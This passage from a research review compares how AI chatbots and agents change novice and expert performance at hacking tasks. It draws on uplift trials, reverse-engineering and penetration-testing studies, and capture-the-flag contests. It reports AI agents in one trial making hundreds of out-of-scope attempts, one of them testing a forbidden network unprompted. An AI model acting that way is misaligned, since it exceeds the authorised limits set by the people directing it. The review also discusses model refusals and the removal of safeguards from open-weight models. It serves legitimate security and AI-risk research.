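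Sarkar later worked with Cursor on a study of 500 companies between July 2025 and March 2026. Melas-Kyriazi introduces it in *Better AI models enable more ambitious work* as a test of whether better models let developers do work that was previously out of reach. Demirer and colleagues report that the study found developers sent agents 44% more messages a week after the late-2025 models came out, with the increase concentrated in more complex tasks. Because developers gave agents harder work soon after better models arrived, a finding about who gains on "hard tasks" may no longer hold after the next model release.

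### Learning to check the AI's work

Judging an agent's output takes knowledge, and using AI may stop people from acquiring it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this in a randomised trial with 52 software engineers, most of them junior. All had used Python at least weekly for more than a year, but none knew Trio, a Python library for programs that handle several jobs at once. They had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio, and half could consult an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

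The AI group scored 50% on average and the others 67%. Anthropic's account of the study describes the AI group's score as "17% lower", but the difference is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the comparison group's score. The gap was widest on questions about debugging (finding out why code fails), which is the skill a person most needs when the AI gets something wrong. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. Some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

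Results varied widely with how people used the assistant. Four participants handed it the whole task. They were the fastest, at 19.5 minutes, and met few or no errors, but averaged 39% on the quiz. Seven asked only conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves. They took 22 minutes and scored 65%. Another four relied on the assistant to find and fix their mistakes. They were the slowest, at 31 minutes, and had the lowest score, 24%. These groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so the better learners may simply have been better programmers.

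*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) found something similar among 55 students. Those with AI finished the exercises in 16 minutes instead of 24 and got higher grades on them. Immediately afterwards, 48% of them could accurately recall a line of the code, compared with 85% of those who worked without AI.

The four engineers who delegated everything are the interesting case for misuse. They didn't understand Trio and didn't need to, because the assistant could do the whole task. Their lack of knowledge would have hurt them only if the assistant had made a mistake they had to find. So a user's skill matters more when the AI fails more often and when the task has more places where it can fail.

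### A simple model of tasks with many steps

A small calculation illustrates how these factors interact. Its numbers are invented, and it isn't a forecast. Suppose that a step succeeds if either the user or the AI can do it. If the user's chance is *u* and the AI's is *a*, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is

*s* = 1 − (1 − *u*)(1 − *a*).

If each step of a task succeeds independently with probability *s*, and all *n* steps must succeed, the task's success rate is *s*^*n*. In this example, *u* is 0.3 for a novice and 0.9 for an expert.

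| Steps | AI's chance per step | Novice, without and with AI | Expert, without and with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 30% → 65% (+35 points) | 90% → 95% (+5 points) |
| 10 | 0.5 | near 0% → 1% (+1 point) | 35% → 60% (+25 points) |
| 10 | 0.95 | near 0% → 70% (+70 points) | 35% → 95% (+60 points) |

On a single step, the novice gains far more because the expert has little room to improve. Over ten steps with the same AI, the expert gains more. The novice still fails about a third of the steps, and one failure ruins the whole task, while the expert makes up for most of the AI's failures. With an AI this good, the expert gains more than the novice on any task with five or more steps.

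A much better AI reverses the order again, so that novices gain more than experts. When the AI has a 0.95 chance of getting each step right, the user rarely has to correct it, so the user's skill matters less, and experts have less room to improve because they start with a high success rate. For a ten-step task, the switch happens when the AI's chance per step reaches about 0.92. Below that level, improvements to the AI can help experts more for a long time before the novices' gain quickly catches up. At 0.95, the AI alone would complete the task 60% of the time and a novice using it would complete it 70% of the time, so the novice's own skill adds only ten percentage points.

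The novices' gain of about one percentage point in the middle row could matter if there are many novices. With 100,000 novices and 1,000 experts, as in the earlier example, AI would add about 1,350 successes among the novices and 250 among the experts.

The model's biggest omission is that users often don't notice when the AI fails. Its formula assumes that the user takes over whenever the AI fails at a step the user could have done. Galiani, López and Sosa (2026), in *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding*, compared agents with chatbots at writing statistical programs. The agent removed almost all the failures in which a program didn't run or left out results, but only about half of those in which the program ran but gave a wrong answer.

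We can add this to the model by assuming that the user tries the AI first, notices a failure with probability *d*, and only then does the step alone. The success rate for a step becomes *a* + (1 − *a*)*du*. If the AI succeeds half the time, the expert must notice about 89% of its failures to do as well as without it. The novice does better even without noticing any, because the AI's 50% success rate is higher than the novice's own 30%. So the same tool can lower an expert's success rate on a single step and raise a novice's. Over ten steps, though, a novice who notices no failures succeeds only 0.1% of the time. Failures are easier to notice at some stages of an attack than at others. An attacker can usually tell whether an attempt to get into a system has worked, but may not find out until much later that an attempt to avoid detection has failed.

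The model also leaves out time, so it can't represent the slowdown METR found or an expert who completes the same attack twice as fast. It doesn't allow second attempts either. If each attempt independently has a 0.5 chance of success, the chance that at least one of two succeeds is 0.75, which helps anyone who can retry without being caught.

The answer can reverse if the AI's success on one step is linked to its success on the others. The model treats the steps as independent, but an AI that understands a system well enough for one step may well manage the others too. In the extreme case, the AI has a 50% chance of being able to do all ten steps and a 50% chance of being able to do none. It still succeeds at half of all steps on average, but the novice's success rate rises from almost nothing to 50%, and the expert's from 35% to 67%. The novice gains 50 percentage points and the expert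 33, compared with 1 and 25 when the steps are independent.

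## Does AI let novices complete a cyberattack they could not complete alone?

Chatbots available up to August 2025 mostly did not let novices complete attacks they could not complete alone. In two studies, people of different skill levels attempted whole attack exercises, and neither study found a reliable increase in the number who finished. In both, the less skilled group seemed to gain more than the more skilled one, but the evidence for that difference is weak.

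### Meta's experiment with Llama 3

The first attempts to test this were very small. In June 2023, DFRLab found that ChatGPT helped its volunteers write working code and commands faster, but that novices were poorly equipped to notice ChatGPT's mistakes.

Meta ran a larger study for the release of its Llama 3 models in July 2024, reported in *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024). The 62 participants were Meta employees who volunteered. Half were experts in offensive security. The other half, whom the paper calls novices, had technical backgrounds but no security expertise, so they probably knew far more about computers than most people who have never hacked anything.

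Each volunteer first spent an hour on an exercise hosted by Hack The Box, a hacking simulation service, with search engines but no language model. They then spent an hour on another exercise of similar difficulty, and the researchers encouraged them to use Llama 3 405B as a chatbot. The exercises followed the usual phases of an attack: surveying the network, finding a weakness, exploiting it and gaining wider privileges. The researchers recorded how many phases each person completed and how long each phase took.

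With the model, novices completed 22% more phases and spent about 9 minutes and 12 seconds less on each. Experts completed 6% fewer phases and saved 1 minute and 44 seconds on each. None of these changes was statistically significant, and no novice finished every phase of either exercise. The novices' time savings came in phases that wouldn't have taken them much longer without the model.

Everyone did the unaided exercise first, so this wasn't a randomised controlled trial, and people could use what they learned in the first hour during the second. Novices have more to learn from an hour's practice than experts do, so practice alone could make the model seem to help novices more. Wan and colleagues acknowledge this practice effect, along with two problems that could have hidden a real benefit. Some second sessions may have overlapped with participants' meetings, and some participants were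 reluctant to interrupt the model's long answers because they wanted the observers to have complete output. The researchers also accept that the study could detect only large effects.

The model's limits may explain why no novice finished. One participant found it good at evaluating possible next steps but poor at identifying specific ways in. In a separate test against a Windows server, with no human helping, Llama 3 found network services efficiently but failed in every attempt to exploit a weakness. If a model can't do the later phases of an attack, a novice has to do them alone.

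### The RAND trial

RAND ran a stronger test for the UK government's AI Security Institute, which wanted to know how AI affects attackers less skilled than expert security researchers. Between September 2025 and January 2026, Aguirre and colleagues gave 157 people exercises in network operations, operating-system exploitation, and finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. The exercises formed three complete attack chains that differed in difficulty.

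The researchers randomly assigned half the participants to use AI and half to work without it. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Sperisen and colleagues, participants used the models as chatbots and had eight hours to work on the challenges.

The trial compared novices with "technical participants", some of whom had a background in cybersecurity. It wasn't designed to study experts, so it can show whether novices gain more than moderately skilled people but not whether they gain more than professional attackers. Meta's study included experts, but its novices all worked at a technology company.

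On the easiest attack chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technical participants. On the harder chains, almost nobody in either group finished, with or without AI. Most estimates of AI's effect on whole-chain completion were not statistically significant. Aguirre and colleagues say the larger estimates for novices "may be indicative" of skill-levelling, but describe the evidence as limited.

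| Change with AI | Less skilled group | More skilled group |
|---|---|---|
| Meta study: phases completed | +22% | −6% |
| Meta study: time per phase | −9 min 12 s | −1 min 44 s |
| RAND trial: completion of the easiest chain | +18 points | +5 points |
| RAND trial: speed among those who finished | 2.2 times as fast | 1.4 times as fast |

All four comparisons favour the less skilled group, but they amount to only two independent results, because each study took both of its measures from the same people. If skill made no difference, both studies would favour that group by chance about a quarter of the time.

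A rough calculation shows how uncertain the gains of 18 points for novices and 5 for technical participants could be. Suppose the 157 participants split evenly into four groups of about 39 (novices and technical participants, each with and without AI) and everyone attempted the easiest chain. Suppose AI raised completion from 30% to 48% for novices and from 60% to 65% for technical participants, where the starting rates are invented. The 95% confidence interval would then run from about −3 to +39 points for the novices' gain, and from about −17 to +43 for the 13 points by which it exceeded the technical participants' gain. On these assumptions, the trial's results would be compatible with technical participants gaining more.

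The models' safeguards also affected the result. Half the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and refusals made them less efficient. The trial therefore measured the uplift from chatbots with safeguards, which is the right measure of how much those products help ordinary users. It probably understates how much the same models could help a novice if they had no safeguards. Uplift without safeguards matters more for open-weight models, because their users can remove them.

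### Onboarding and execution

AI helped novices most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift. They think AI gave novices some combination of basic skills and motivation to carry on. They contrast it with "execution" uplift, where AI makes people better at every task in the chain.

An invented example shows how onboarding help differs from execution help. Suppose an attack has five stages. Without AI, 40% of novices pass the first stage, and 80% of those who reach each later stage pass it. Onboarding help doubles the first-stage pass rate to 80% and leaves the later rates unchanged. Execution help raises each pass rate by 15%, from 40% to 46% at the first stage and from 80% to 92% at each later stage.

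| Share of all novices who have passed | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Stage 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 40% | 32% | 26% | 20% | 16% |
| Onboarding help only | 80% | 64% | 51% | 41% | 33% |
| Execution help only | 46% | 42% | 39% | 36% | 33% |

Both kinds of help raise the share who complete the attack from 16% to 33%. With onboarding help, the gap over the unaided group is widest at the first stage, at 40 percentage points, and shrinks at every later stage. With execution help, the gap starts at 6 points and grows to 17 by the last stage. The RAND result looks more like the onboarding pattern.

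In the example, onboarding help can multiply the completion rate by at most 2.5, by making the first stage certain. On a harder chain, where only 1% of those who pass the first stage finish, the same help would raise completion from 0.4% to 1%. This may be why novices could gain at the start of the harder chains while almost none of them finished. Execution help compounds across stages. If AI makes each of five stages 1.5 times as likely to succeed, the whole attack becomes about 7.6 times as likely to succeed.

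The pattern has other possible explanations. The chatbots may have been able to answer only the first questions, in which case the novices might have learned nothing and become no more motivated. Few novices got far into the harder chains, so there was also less data on whether AI helped with later questions.

Randomisation makes the AI and non-AI groups comparable at the start, but the comparison also becomes less fair at later stages of the attack. Participants who reach those stages with AI include some who would have dropped out early without it, and these people are probably weaker on average than those who got through alone. If the remaining participants in both groups then do equally well, AI may have been helping the weaker group. To measure execution uplift properly, researchers could start some participants at a later stage, with the earlier stages already completed, and randomise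 access to AI from there.

It would also help to separate AI's effect on skill from its effect on motivation. A volunteer who gets stuck may lose interest, while a criminal who expects to make money may keep going. If AI mainly kept volunteers motivated, the trial may overstate how much it helps determined criminals. It may still be a good guide to how much AI helps people who are curious about hacking but would normally give up early. A comparison group with a good beginner's tutorial would show how much of the onboarding gain came from basic instruction, and larger payments for finishing would show how much came from persistence.

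Aguirre and colleagues recommend that AI developers avoid enabling new would-be attackers while continuing to develop advanced cyber capabilities. They also advise companies' security teams to prepare for attackers who persist longer with AI's help. Both recommendations make sense if AI's main effect is to get people started. Aguirre and colleagues want future measurements to focus on bottlenecks, the tasks where a little uplift could quickly produce more successful attacks. In the example above, the bottleneck is the first stage. Guaranteeing success there multiplies the chance of completing the attack by 2.5, compared with only 1.25 for any one later stage.

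### Speed among those who finished

Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI as without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. These figures are weak evidence that AI sped up either group, or that it helped novices more, because the estimates weren't statistically significant and compare only people who finished.

Averages like these can hide a speed-up if AI also helps weaker novices finish. Suppose three of ten unaided novices finish, in 3, 4 and 5 hours, for an average of 4 hours. AI halves the time for novices like these, to 1.5, 2 and 2.5 hours. It also lets three weaker novices finish, in 6, 7 and 7.5 hours. The average for the six who finish with AI is about 4.4 hours, so AI appears to slow people down even though it helped all six.

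If something like this happened on the easiest chain, where AI seems to have helped more novices finish, 2.2 is too low. The bias can also go the other way. If refusals or bad advice made slower novices give up, the remaining finishers would be unusually quick, and AI's effect on speed would look larger than it was.

Wan and colleagues presented speed in a better way. For each group, they plotted the share of started phases that people completed within a given number of minutes. Unfinished phases stay in the total, so dropping out can't make a group look faster. The method still leaves out phases that people never reached. For whole attacks, a trial could report the share of all participants in each group who had finished after two, four and eight hours.

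### How much a null result rules out

The RAND trial's null results mean different things for the hard and easy chains. Almost nobody with AI finished the hard chains. The uplift in percentage points can't be larger than the AI group's success rate, so this rules out a large uplift regardless of the comparison group's success rate. For example, if none of 78 people with AI had finished a chain, the true success rate for people like them would probably be below 4%. The trial's result is good evidence that 2025 chatbots didn't let most novices carry out difficult attacks within a day.

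The trial doesn't rule out a large relative increase in novices' success rate. AI might have raised their chances from 0.1% to 1%, and a trial of this size would very probably have missed the change. Such an increase would matter if many people tried. Real attackers can also work for weeks and try many targets, which a single eight-hour exercise can't capture.

On the easiest chain, the estimated gain for novices was 18 points, which was not statistically significant but would be a serious increase if real. Summarizing this result as "no significant uplift" would therefore be misleading. Treating every non-significant result as proof of safety would also give developers an incentive to run small trials, which rarely find significant effects.

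A null result also applies only to the models tested, as a similar study in biology illustrates. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory work between June and August 2025. Only 5.2% of those with AI completed the whole workflow, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet (p = 0.759). One possible explanation was that chatbots can't teach the practical skills people learn at the bench, which would be a lasting limit.

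*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) checked that reading against transcripts of participants' conversations. It found that the models had often given incorrect advice, so a lack of practical know-how wasn't the only barrier. It also found that 2026 models gave more accurate advice, which suggests that better models could remove at least part of the obstacle.

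The RAND result became outdated even faster. Sperisen and colleagues gave the same challenges to an AI agent using models available in April 2026, and it solved each one in under an hour.

### A clear gain for experienced testers

A later trial found a large effect with only 40 people, about a quarter of RAND's sample. *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) paired penetration testers by experience and randomly gave one member of each pair an AI agent, Claude Code running the DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash model. Everyone had eight hours to attack a simulated company network, which had an outer zone that anyone could reach and three internal networks behind a firewall.

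Participants could report any number of security weaknesses, provided they could prove them, and experts awarded points for each based on its severity. Testers with AI averaged 65.95 points, compared with 26.75 for those without it. The AI user scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs. AI also helped people get further into the network. Of the 20 testers with AI, 13 found weaknesses in the internal networks, compared with 3 of the 20 without it. However, the highest individual score, 158, came from someone working without AI.

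A small trial can therefore detect an effect if it is large enough. This trial differed from the RAND trial in several ways, including its use of an agent, a newer model and a score that gave credit for partial success. It also differed in its participants, who all had practical penetration-testing experience. In each group, 13 had worked independently over a sustained period or had extensive experience. The trial shows that AI can greatly help people who already know how to attack a network, but it included no novices.

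Yu and colleagues also ran the agent without a human for the same length of time. It scored 76, above the average of either group, but never got into the internal networks. A novice who left everything to this agent might also find many weaknesses in the outer zone and get no further. But this was a single run, and 7 of the 20 experienced testers using the same agent also found nothing in the internal networks.

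## In which security tasks does AI close the skill gap?

The best evidence that AI narrows a skill gap in security comes from reverse engineering, working out what a compiled program does without its source code. Trials of whole attacks, like RAND's, show little about which tasks novices catch up on, because so few people finish. Studies of single tasks and hacking contests, which collect more results per person, suggest that AI helps less skilled people most with recognising standard things, and less where the work is unusual or the AI's answer is hard to check.

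### Reading compiled programs

Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026), in *Decompiling the Synergy*, asked 24 self-described novices and 24 self-described experts to explain how to get a protected file out of two small programs. Each person used AI on one program, chosen at random, and worked without it on the other. The AI was built into a standard reverse-engineering tool, with a chat box and buttons for tasks such as summarising a function (a named block of code), renaming it or looking for vulnerabilities. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024.

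Two researchers marked each written explanation out of eight, then divided the mark by the minutes spent to get an "understanding rate". Novices' rate rose from 0.04 to 0.07 points a minute with AI (p = 0.03), an increase of about 98% using the unrounded rates. Experts' rate hardly changed. The rate for novices with AI was statistically indistinguishable from the rate for experts, whether or not the experts had AI.

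These novices had about two years of reverse-engineering experience on average, compared with six for the experts, and the researchers mainly recruited people who had already used AI for this work. AI therefore narrowed a gap closer to the one between junior and senior practitioners than to the one between beginners and experts.

The understanding rate also favors people who stop early. Someone who earns one point in 10 minutes has the same rate as someone who earns all eight in 80. Basque and colleagues don't report marks and times separately for sessions with and without AI, so it isn't clear whether novices with AI understood more or just reached the same understanding sooner. Over all sessions, experts averaged 4.8 points out of eight and novices 3.1, which may not be enough understanding for an attacker to find a way into a program.

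The paper gives two figures for novices' unaided rate. The 98% rise is calculated from 0.04, but a passage checking that the experts were more skilled gives 0.06, which would shrink the rise to about 17%. The 0.06 is probably an average of sessions with and without AI, reported as unaided by mistake, in which case the 98% figure stands. It is roughly midway between the 0.04 without AI and the 0.07 with it, and the marks reported as unaided in the same passage match the averages over all sessions.

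A bigger weakness is that the paper doesn't test whether novices gained more than experts. One group can show a significant gain and the other a non-significant one even when the true gains are similar. With 24 people in each group, finding no difference between aided novices and experts doesn't show that they performed equally well.

Results also varied widely around the averages. Five of the ten people with the highest rates when using AI were novices, as were nine of the ten with the lowest. AI may have brought some novices up to expert level and left others far behind. The weakest ten used AI at least as much as the strongest ten, averaging 37 queries against 29, though the difference could be due to chance. The strongest ten stood out for their timing. Nine of them typically asked all their questions about a function the first time they opened it, then moved on.

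### Standard code and custom code

Experts gained nothing overall because AI sped them up on some parts of the program and slowed them down on others. Compared with experts working without AI, those who used it were more than twice as fast on four functions that implemented well-known algorithms, but took at least three times as long on two functions that the researchers had written for the study.

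The AI's suggested function names show a similar split. It accurately named 85% of the functions that implemented standard algorithms, compared with 66% for people. For the other functions, the AI's accuracy was 57% and people's was 65%, but the difference wasn't significant.

This pattern would explain why novices gained more. Standard algorithms are publicly documented, and models were trained on many copies of them. Experts have also seen many copies and can often recognise one at a glance, so AI gives novices an ability that experts already have. Custom code is new to everyone, and AI can only guess at it. The main weaknesses in both test programs were in custom code for handling passwords and files. AI could therefore deal with the routine parts quickly for a novice but leave the novice to work through the code that contained those weaknesses.

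The AI was worst at finding vulnerabilities, the task an attacker would most want done. Three participants each reported a nonexistent memory flaw that the AI had suggested, and they spent more than three times as long as average on the functions concerned. Participants who used the vulnerability button more also got lower marks, but the button may not have been the cause. Those who were already stuck may have pressed it more, and participants used it in only 34 of 1,517 interactions. The AI's weakness at this task is the finding most likely to be out of date, because later models are much better at it.

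Participants could read the programs but not run them, so they could not quickly test a false lead. Bad suggestions therefore probably did more harm than they would to a real attacker with a copy of the software, who could try the supposed flaw and see it fail.

### Penetration testing

In the trial by Yu and colleagues, experienced testers with an agent far outscored those without one, but the trial can't show directly whether AI narrowed a skill gap. The researchers sorted participants into four levels of experience only to form matched pairs, and they report no scores by level. Such scores would reveal little about the least experienced participants anyway, because each group had only one person at the lowest level.

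The spread of scores gives an indirect clue that AI narrows the skill gap. The median was much higher with AI than without it (56.5 versus 13), but the highest score was not (135 versus 158). However, the top score in a group of 20 depends heavily on who happens to be in it, and at least one person with AI scored only 12.

AI made the most difference in getting from the outer part of the network into the internal networks, which 13 testers managed with AI and 3 without it. All 40 testers got a foothold in the outer part, so AI couldn't raise the success rate there. Testers who reached the internal networks proved weaknesses on about as many targets with AI (7.8 on average) as without it (8.0).

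The agent running alone never got inside. It stayed on one outer website, which kept yielding results, and finished with 22 proven weaknesses. One tester's agent stalled on the same website until the tester told it to switch to a different application, through which it got inside. Another tester's agent concluded that it had run out of options, but it got inside after the tester told it to keep looking. A third tester accepted a similar conclusion from their agent and stopped.

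Experience probably helps with decisions like these, but Yu and colleagues don't compare the experience of testers who made good decisions with that of testers who made bad ones. A persistent novice could also give the advice to "keep looking." Testers who intervened more often did score higher (a correlation of 0.70), but this may be partly because a successful attack gives the tester more decisions to make.

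Twelve of the 13 AI users who got inside went through the same application. Two of the three unaided testers instead went through a network gateway, which no AI user managed to exploit. One AI user told the agent to try the gateway, but the attempt failed. AI's advantage might have been much smaller on a network without that one vulnerable application, and the study used only one network.

Testers with AI also strayed outside the authorised targets far more often. Fifteen of the 20 did so at least once, compared with two of the 20 without AI. The AI group made 505 out-of-scope attempts and the other group made eight, although four people accounted for 87% of the 505. In one case the agent found a forbidden network while testing permitted ones and tested it without being instructed to. Testing out of scope is a legal risk for a professional. A criminal has no authorised scope to respect, but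 careless probing could still alert the target's defenders, and the study's scoring did not account for stealth.

False claims were less of a problem than in the reverse-engineering study. Experts rejected 26% of findings from AI users and, as the published totals imply, about 19% of findings from non-users. The two studies are only loosely comparable because they measured errors differently and used models from different years. Still, the agent could test its attempts against a live target, which should especially help less skilled users because it takes little knowledge to see that an attempt has worked.

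### One contest, two headlines

Hack The Box, whose exercises Meta used in its Llama 3 study, ran a 72-hour contest called NeuroGrid in November 2025, with 36 challenges. The company's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report* compares 120 teams that ran AI agents under human supervision with 958 human-only teams.

News outlets drew opposite conclusions from the results. IT Brief New Zealand's headline, *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026), suggests that AI widens the gap. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reported that AI's advantage was largest among lower-ranked teams and narrowed as skill increased. The data support both conclusions, because one emphasises speed and the other the number of challenges solved.

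| Teams compared | Solve rate of AI teams, as a multiple of human-only teams' | Speed of AI teams, as a multiple of human-only teams' |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| Top 25% | 2.84 | not given |
| Top 10% | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Top 5% | 1.69 | 4.1 |

These trends are compatible because a team that can already solve most of the challenges has few left to solve, so AI can mainly save it time. The solve-rate multiple would fall even if AI gave every team the same number of extra solves, because those solves produce a larger multiple for a team that would otherwise have solved few.

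Neither trend is good evidence of how AI affects people of different skill levels. Teams chose whether to enter with AI, and a team able to connect an agent to a hacking platform probably has better engineers than a casual entrant. Of the human-only teams that attempted a challenge, 54% solved none, compared with 27% of the AI teams. Among teams that solved at least one, AI teams solved 27% of the challenges and human-only teams 16%, only about a 1.7-fold advantage. Much of the overall 3.2-fold advantage therefore seems to come from the larger share of human-only teams that solved nothing. AI may have helped weak teams get started, as it seemed to in RAND's trial, or the human-only contest may have attracted more casual entrants.

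Hack The Box also grouped teams by final rank, which AI had already influenced, so a team of novices that reached the top 5% because of AI would count as elite. If the company ranked AI teams separately from the others, its elite AI group had only six teams. If it ranked them all together, it compared teams with similar results, which by itself would push the solve-rate multiple towards one.

The claim that AI "hinders rookies" is even weaker. It rests on Hack The Box's press release, which reports that lower-performing AI teams were 12.5% slower and often got stuck in unproductive loops. In the same release, Hack The Box says AI helped lower-ranked teams solve "meaningfully more challenges". If weak teams solved these extra challenges slowly, that could have lowered their average speed, as with the finishing times in RAND's trial.

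The published speeds also conflict. The benchmark report says AI teams were 43% faster across all teams that solved anything, while Help Net Security describes them as marginally slower on average. The report uses medians, so both could be right if a minority of AI teams got stuck for a very long time.

How AI's advantage changes with difficulty also depends on the measure. Hack The Box found that the advantage rose from 2.4x on very easy challenges to 3.89x on medium ones, then fell to 2.97x on hard ones. The company calls this a "difficulty paradox" and recommends giving AI to mid-career staff first. In percentage points, however, the advantage shrank from 23.5 on very easy challenges (42.6% solved by AI teams against 19.1% by human-only teams) to about 14 on easy ones (20.1% against 5.9%). At 3.89x, the gap on medium challenges would return to 23.5 points only if human-only teams solved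 about 8% of them, more than they solved of the easy ones.

The best human-only team solved all 36 challenges, and the best AI team solved 32. Every AI team failed to solve the same three challenges. So as of late 2025, the best people could still do things that supervised agents couldn't, though the winners might have finished sooner with AI.

### Prompting and delegation

Some of the variation among less skilled people seems to come from how they use AI. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026; since retitled *From Assistance to Autonomy*) studied 41 competitors in a 24-hour university contest with 17 new challenges. Participants used an assistant built on Anthropic's Claude models, and the researchers analysed 2,299 messages. Because everyone had access to AI, the study can't measure uplift, but it does show how people of different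 skill levels used the same tool.

People with more AI experience succeeded in 62% of the tasks they worked on with the assistant, compared with 27% for people with little experience. The experienced users more often guided the model through a problem step by step. Those with little experience ran into more errors and received 91% of the model's refusals. One of them was refused after asking for a target's social security number without indicating that this was part of a contest.

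Tang and colleagues conclude that AI expertise can partly make up for a lack of security knowledge. They report that 64% of participants with little knowledge of the contest's subjects but a lot of AI experience got intermediate to high scores, while 85% of those with neither kind of expertise solved at most one challenge.

This conclusion is shaky for two reasons. The study measures AI expertise by the number of security challenges a person has solved with AI, so a high score partly reflects practice at hacking. The group sizes are also inconsistent. The paper's breakdown of participants allows for at most three people with low security expertise and high AI expertise, and a group that small can't produce a figure of 64%, so the paper must define the groups differently in different places.

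In the reverse-engineering study, by contrast, Basque and colleagues found no link between participants' previous use of AI and their performance. The design of the tools may explain the difference. Participants in this study mostly pressed buttons that sent prompts the researchers had written, and only 5% of interactions went through the chat box. In the university contest, people had to write their own prompts. If so, skill at prompting is a weak barrier to misuse, because a better interface can remove the need for it.

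Security knowledge was harder to replace. The person who wrote the contest's challenges reviewed a sample of the conversations and found that knowledgeable users told the model what they suspected and gave it relevant details, such as an odd delay in a server's replies. On hard challenges, people with little knowledge gave too little context at the start and then kept refining an approach that couldn't work.

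Most participants had expected to work with the AI by trial and error, but during the contest they most often pasted in the whole challenge with an instruction such as "solve this". They typically ran the commands it suggested and returned the output within 23 seconds, and they rejected its suggestions less than 1% of the time. Many in the weakest teams submitted the same challenge repeatedly, hoping for a better answer, which Tang and colleagues call "answer shopping". It worked 13% of the time, about half the success rate of inexperienced AI users in general. The rate may be lower because they did this on harder challenges. But they also repeated the request within one conversation, where the earlier failed attempts could steer the model towards the same mistakes.

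One competitor with no experience in any of the contest's subjects did much better by asking the assistant to explain things and using the answers in the next request. They solved several challenges and had the second-highest score among those with no experience. CyLab Academy's *Skill or Shortcut*, which draws on data from a competition platform, likewise describes newcomers getting started faster, but also a widening gap between the ability to use AI and the ability to supervise it.

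Tang and colleagues also ran agents on the same challenges without human help, in 12 combinations of software and model. The best scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place among the human teams, and cost under $100. Four of the 12 combinations solved all three cryptography challenges, which mostly required writing and running a script. None solved all three in reverse engineering, the only category in which human teams had a higher solve rate than the agents.

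A user's skill should matter least where the agent can finish the task alone, so these results suggest that AI would close the gap more in cryptography puzzles than in reverse engineering. This conclusion is tentative because there were only three challenges of each kind. The order of the categories also differs between contests. Agents did better than human teams at forensics (recovering evidence from files and logs) in this contest, but in NeuroGrid, AI had its smallest advantage in forensics.

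When the best agent's developers helped it with the five challenges it had failed, it solved two of them and moved into first place. One was a reverse-engineering challenge in which the agent had used up its budget trying to run a program that needed a screen. A person with reverse-engineering experience told it to read the code instead, supplied a file it couldn't download, and later told it to look more widely through the program. The interventions were small, but a novice might not have known to make them.

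### One novice with an agent

Schachner and Wachter's case study, *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, followed a single participant, one of its two authors. She was a computer science student who had about six years of experience operating IT systems but had never tried hacking. After practising on other challenges, she used an AI agent on five from Austria's national cybersecurity contest and solved four. The study compared her with 29 people who had attempted the contest and answered a survey.

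| Challenge, with its official difficulty | Novice with an agent | Average of surveyed competitors |
|---|---|---|
| Software exploitation, beginner | 7 hours, 19 attempts | 1.8 hours, 4.4 attempts |
| Web, easy | 1 hour, 5 attempts | 0.8 hours, 1.7 attempts |
| Miscellaneous, easy | 1 hour, 5 attempts | 2.3 hours, 2.7 attempts |
| Cryptography, medium | Unsolved after 10 hours and 20 attempts | 3.3 hours, 2.3 attempts |
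| Reverse engineering, hard | 4 hours, 10 attempts | 7.7 hours, 5 attempts |

On the challenges she solved, she needed about two to four times as many attempts as the others, but each took her only 12 to 24 minutes on average. AI seems to have let her replace judgment with quick trial and error. That would work less well against a real target, whose owner may notice repeated attempts.

Of the challenges she solved, the one for beginners took her the longest, because the agent couldn't operate a debugging tool properly and she had to do a calculation by hand. How hard a challenge was for her depended more on what the agent couldn't do than on the challenge's official difficulty.

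The study can't show how much of this was due to AI, since she attempted none of the challenges without it. The comparison is also rough, because only 4 to 18 people answered for each challenge, they reported their own times, and most of those surveyed had some experience using AI in their work. Someone without her years in IT might have been unable to do the calculation.

### The evidence by task

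Two of these studies randomised access to AI, and of those, only Basque and colleagues reported results by skill. Their finding on reverse engineering therefore deserves the most weight on whether AI closes the skill gap, even though they used the oldest models.

| Task | Who gained | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding small compiled programs (Basque and colleagues) | Junior practitioners roughly doubled their rate; experts' rate hardly changed | Moderate: randomised, but with old models and no direct test of the difference |
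| Recognising standard algorithms (Basque and colleagues) | Experts got faster; probably a larger benefit for juniors | Weak on the gap: the speed result covers four functions and experts only |
| Analysing custom code (Basque and colleagues) | Experts got slower; no clear effect for juniors | Weak: two functions |
| Attacking a simulated company network (Yu and colleagues) | Experienced testers, especially in reaching internal networks | Strong for the average gain on this one network; very weak on the gap, with no results by experience |
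| Number of contest challenges solved (Hack The Box) | Lower-ranked teams, measured as a ratio | Weak: teams chose whether to use AI, and rank reflects results |
| Speed on contest challenges (Hack The Box) | Elite teams | Weak: the same problems, and perhaps only six elite AI teams |
| Contest challenges with an assistant (Tang and colleagues) | People with AI experience, including some with little security knowledge | Weak: no comparison group, and inconsistent group sizes |
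| Contest challenges with an agent (*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*) | One novice with an IT background, who solved four of five | Very weak: one person, with no attempt made without AI |

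## Does the user's skill still matter when an AI agent does the hacking?

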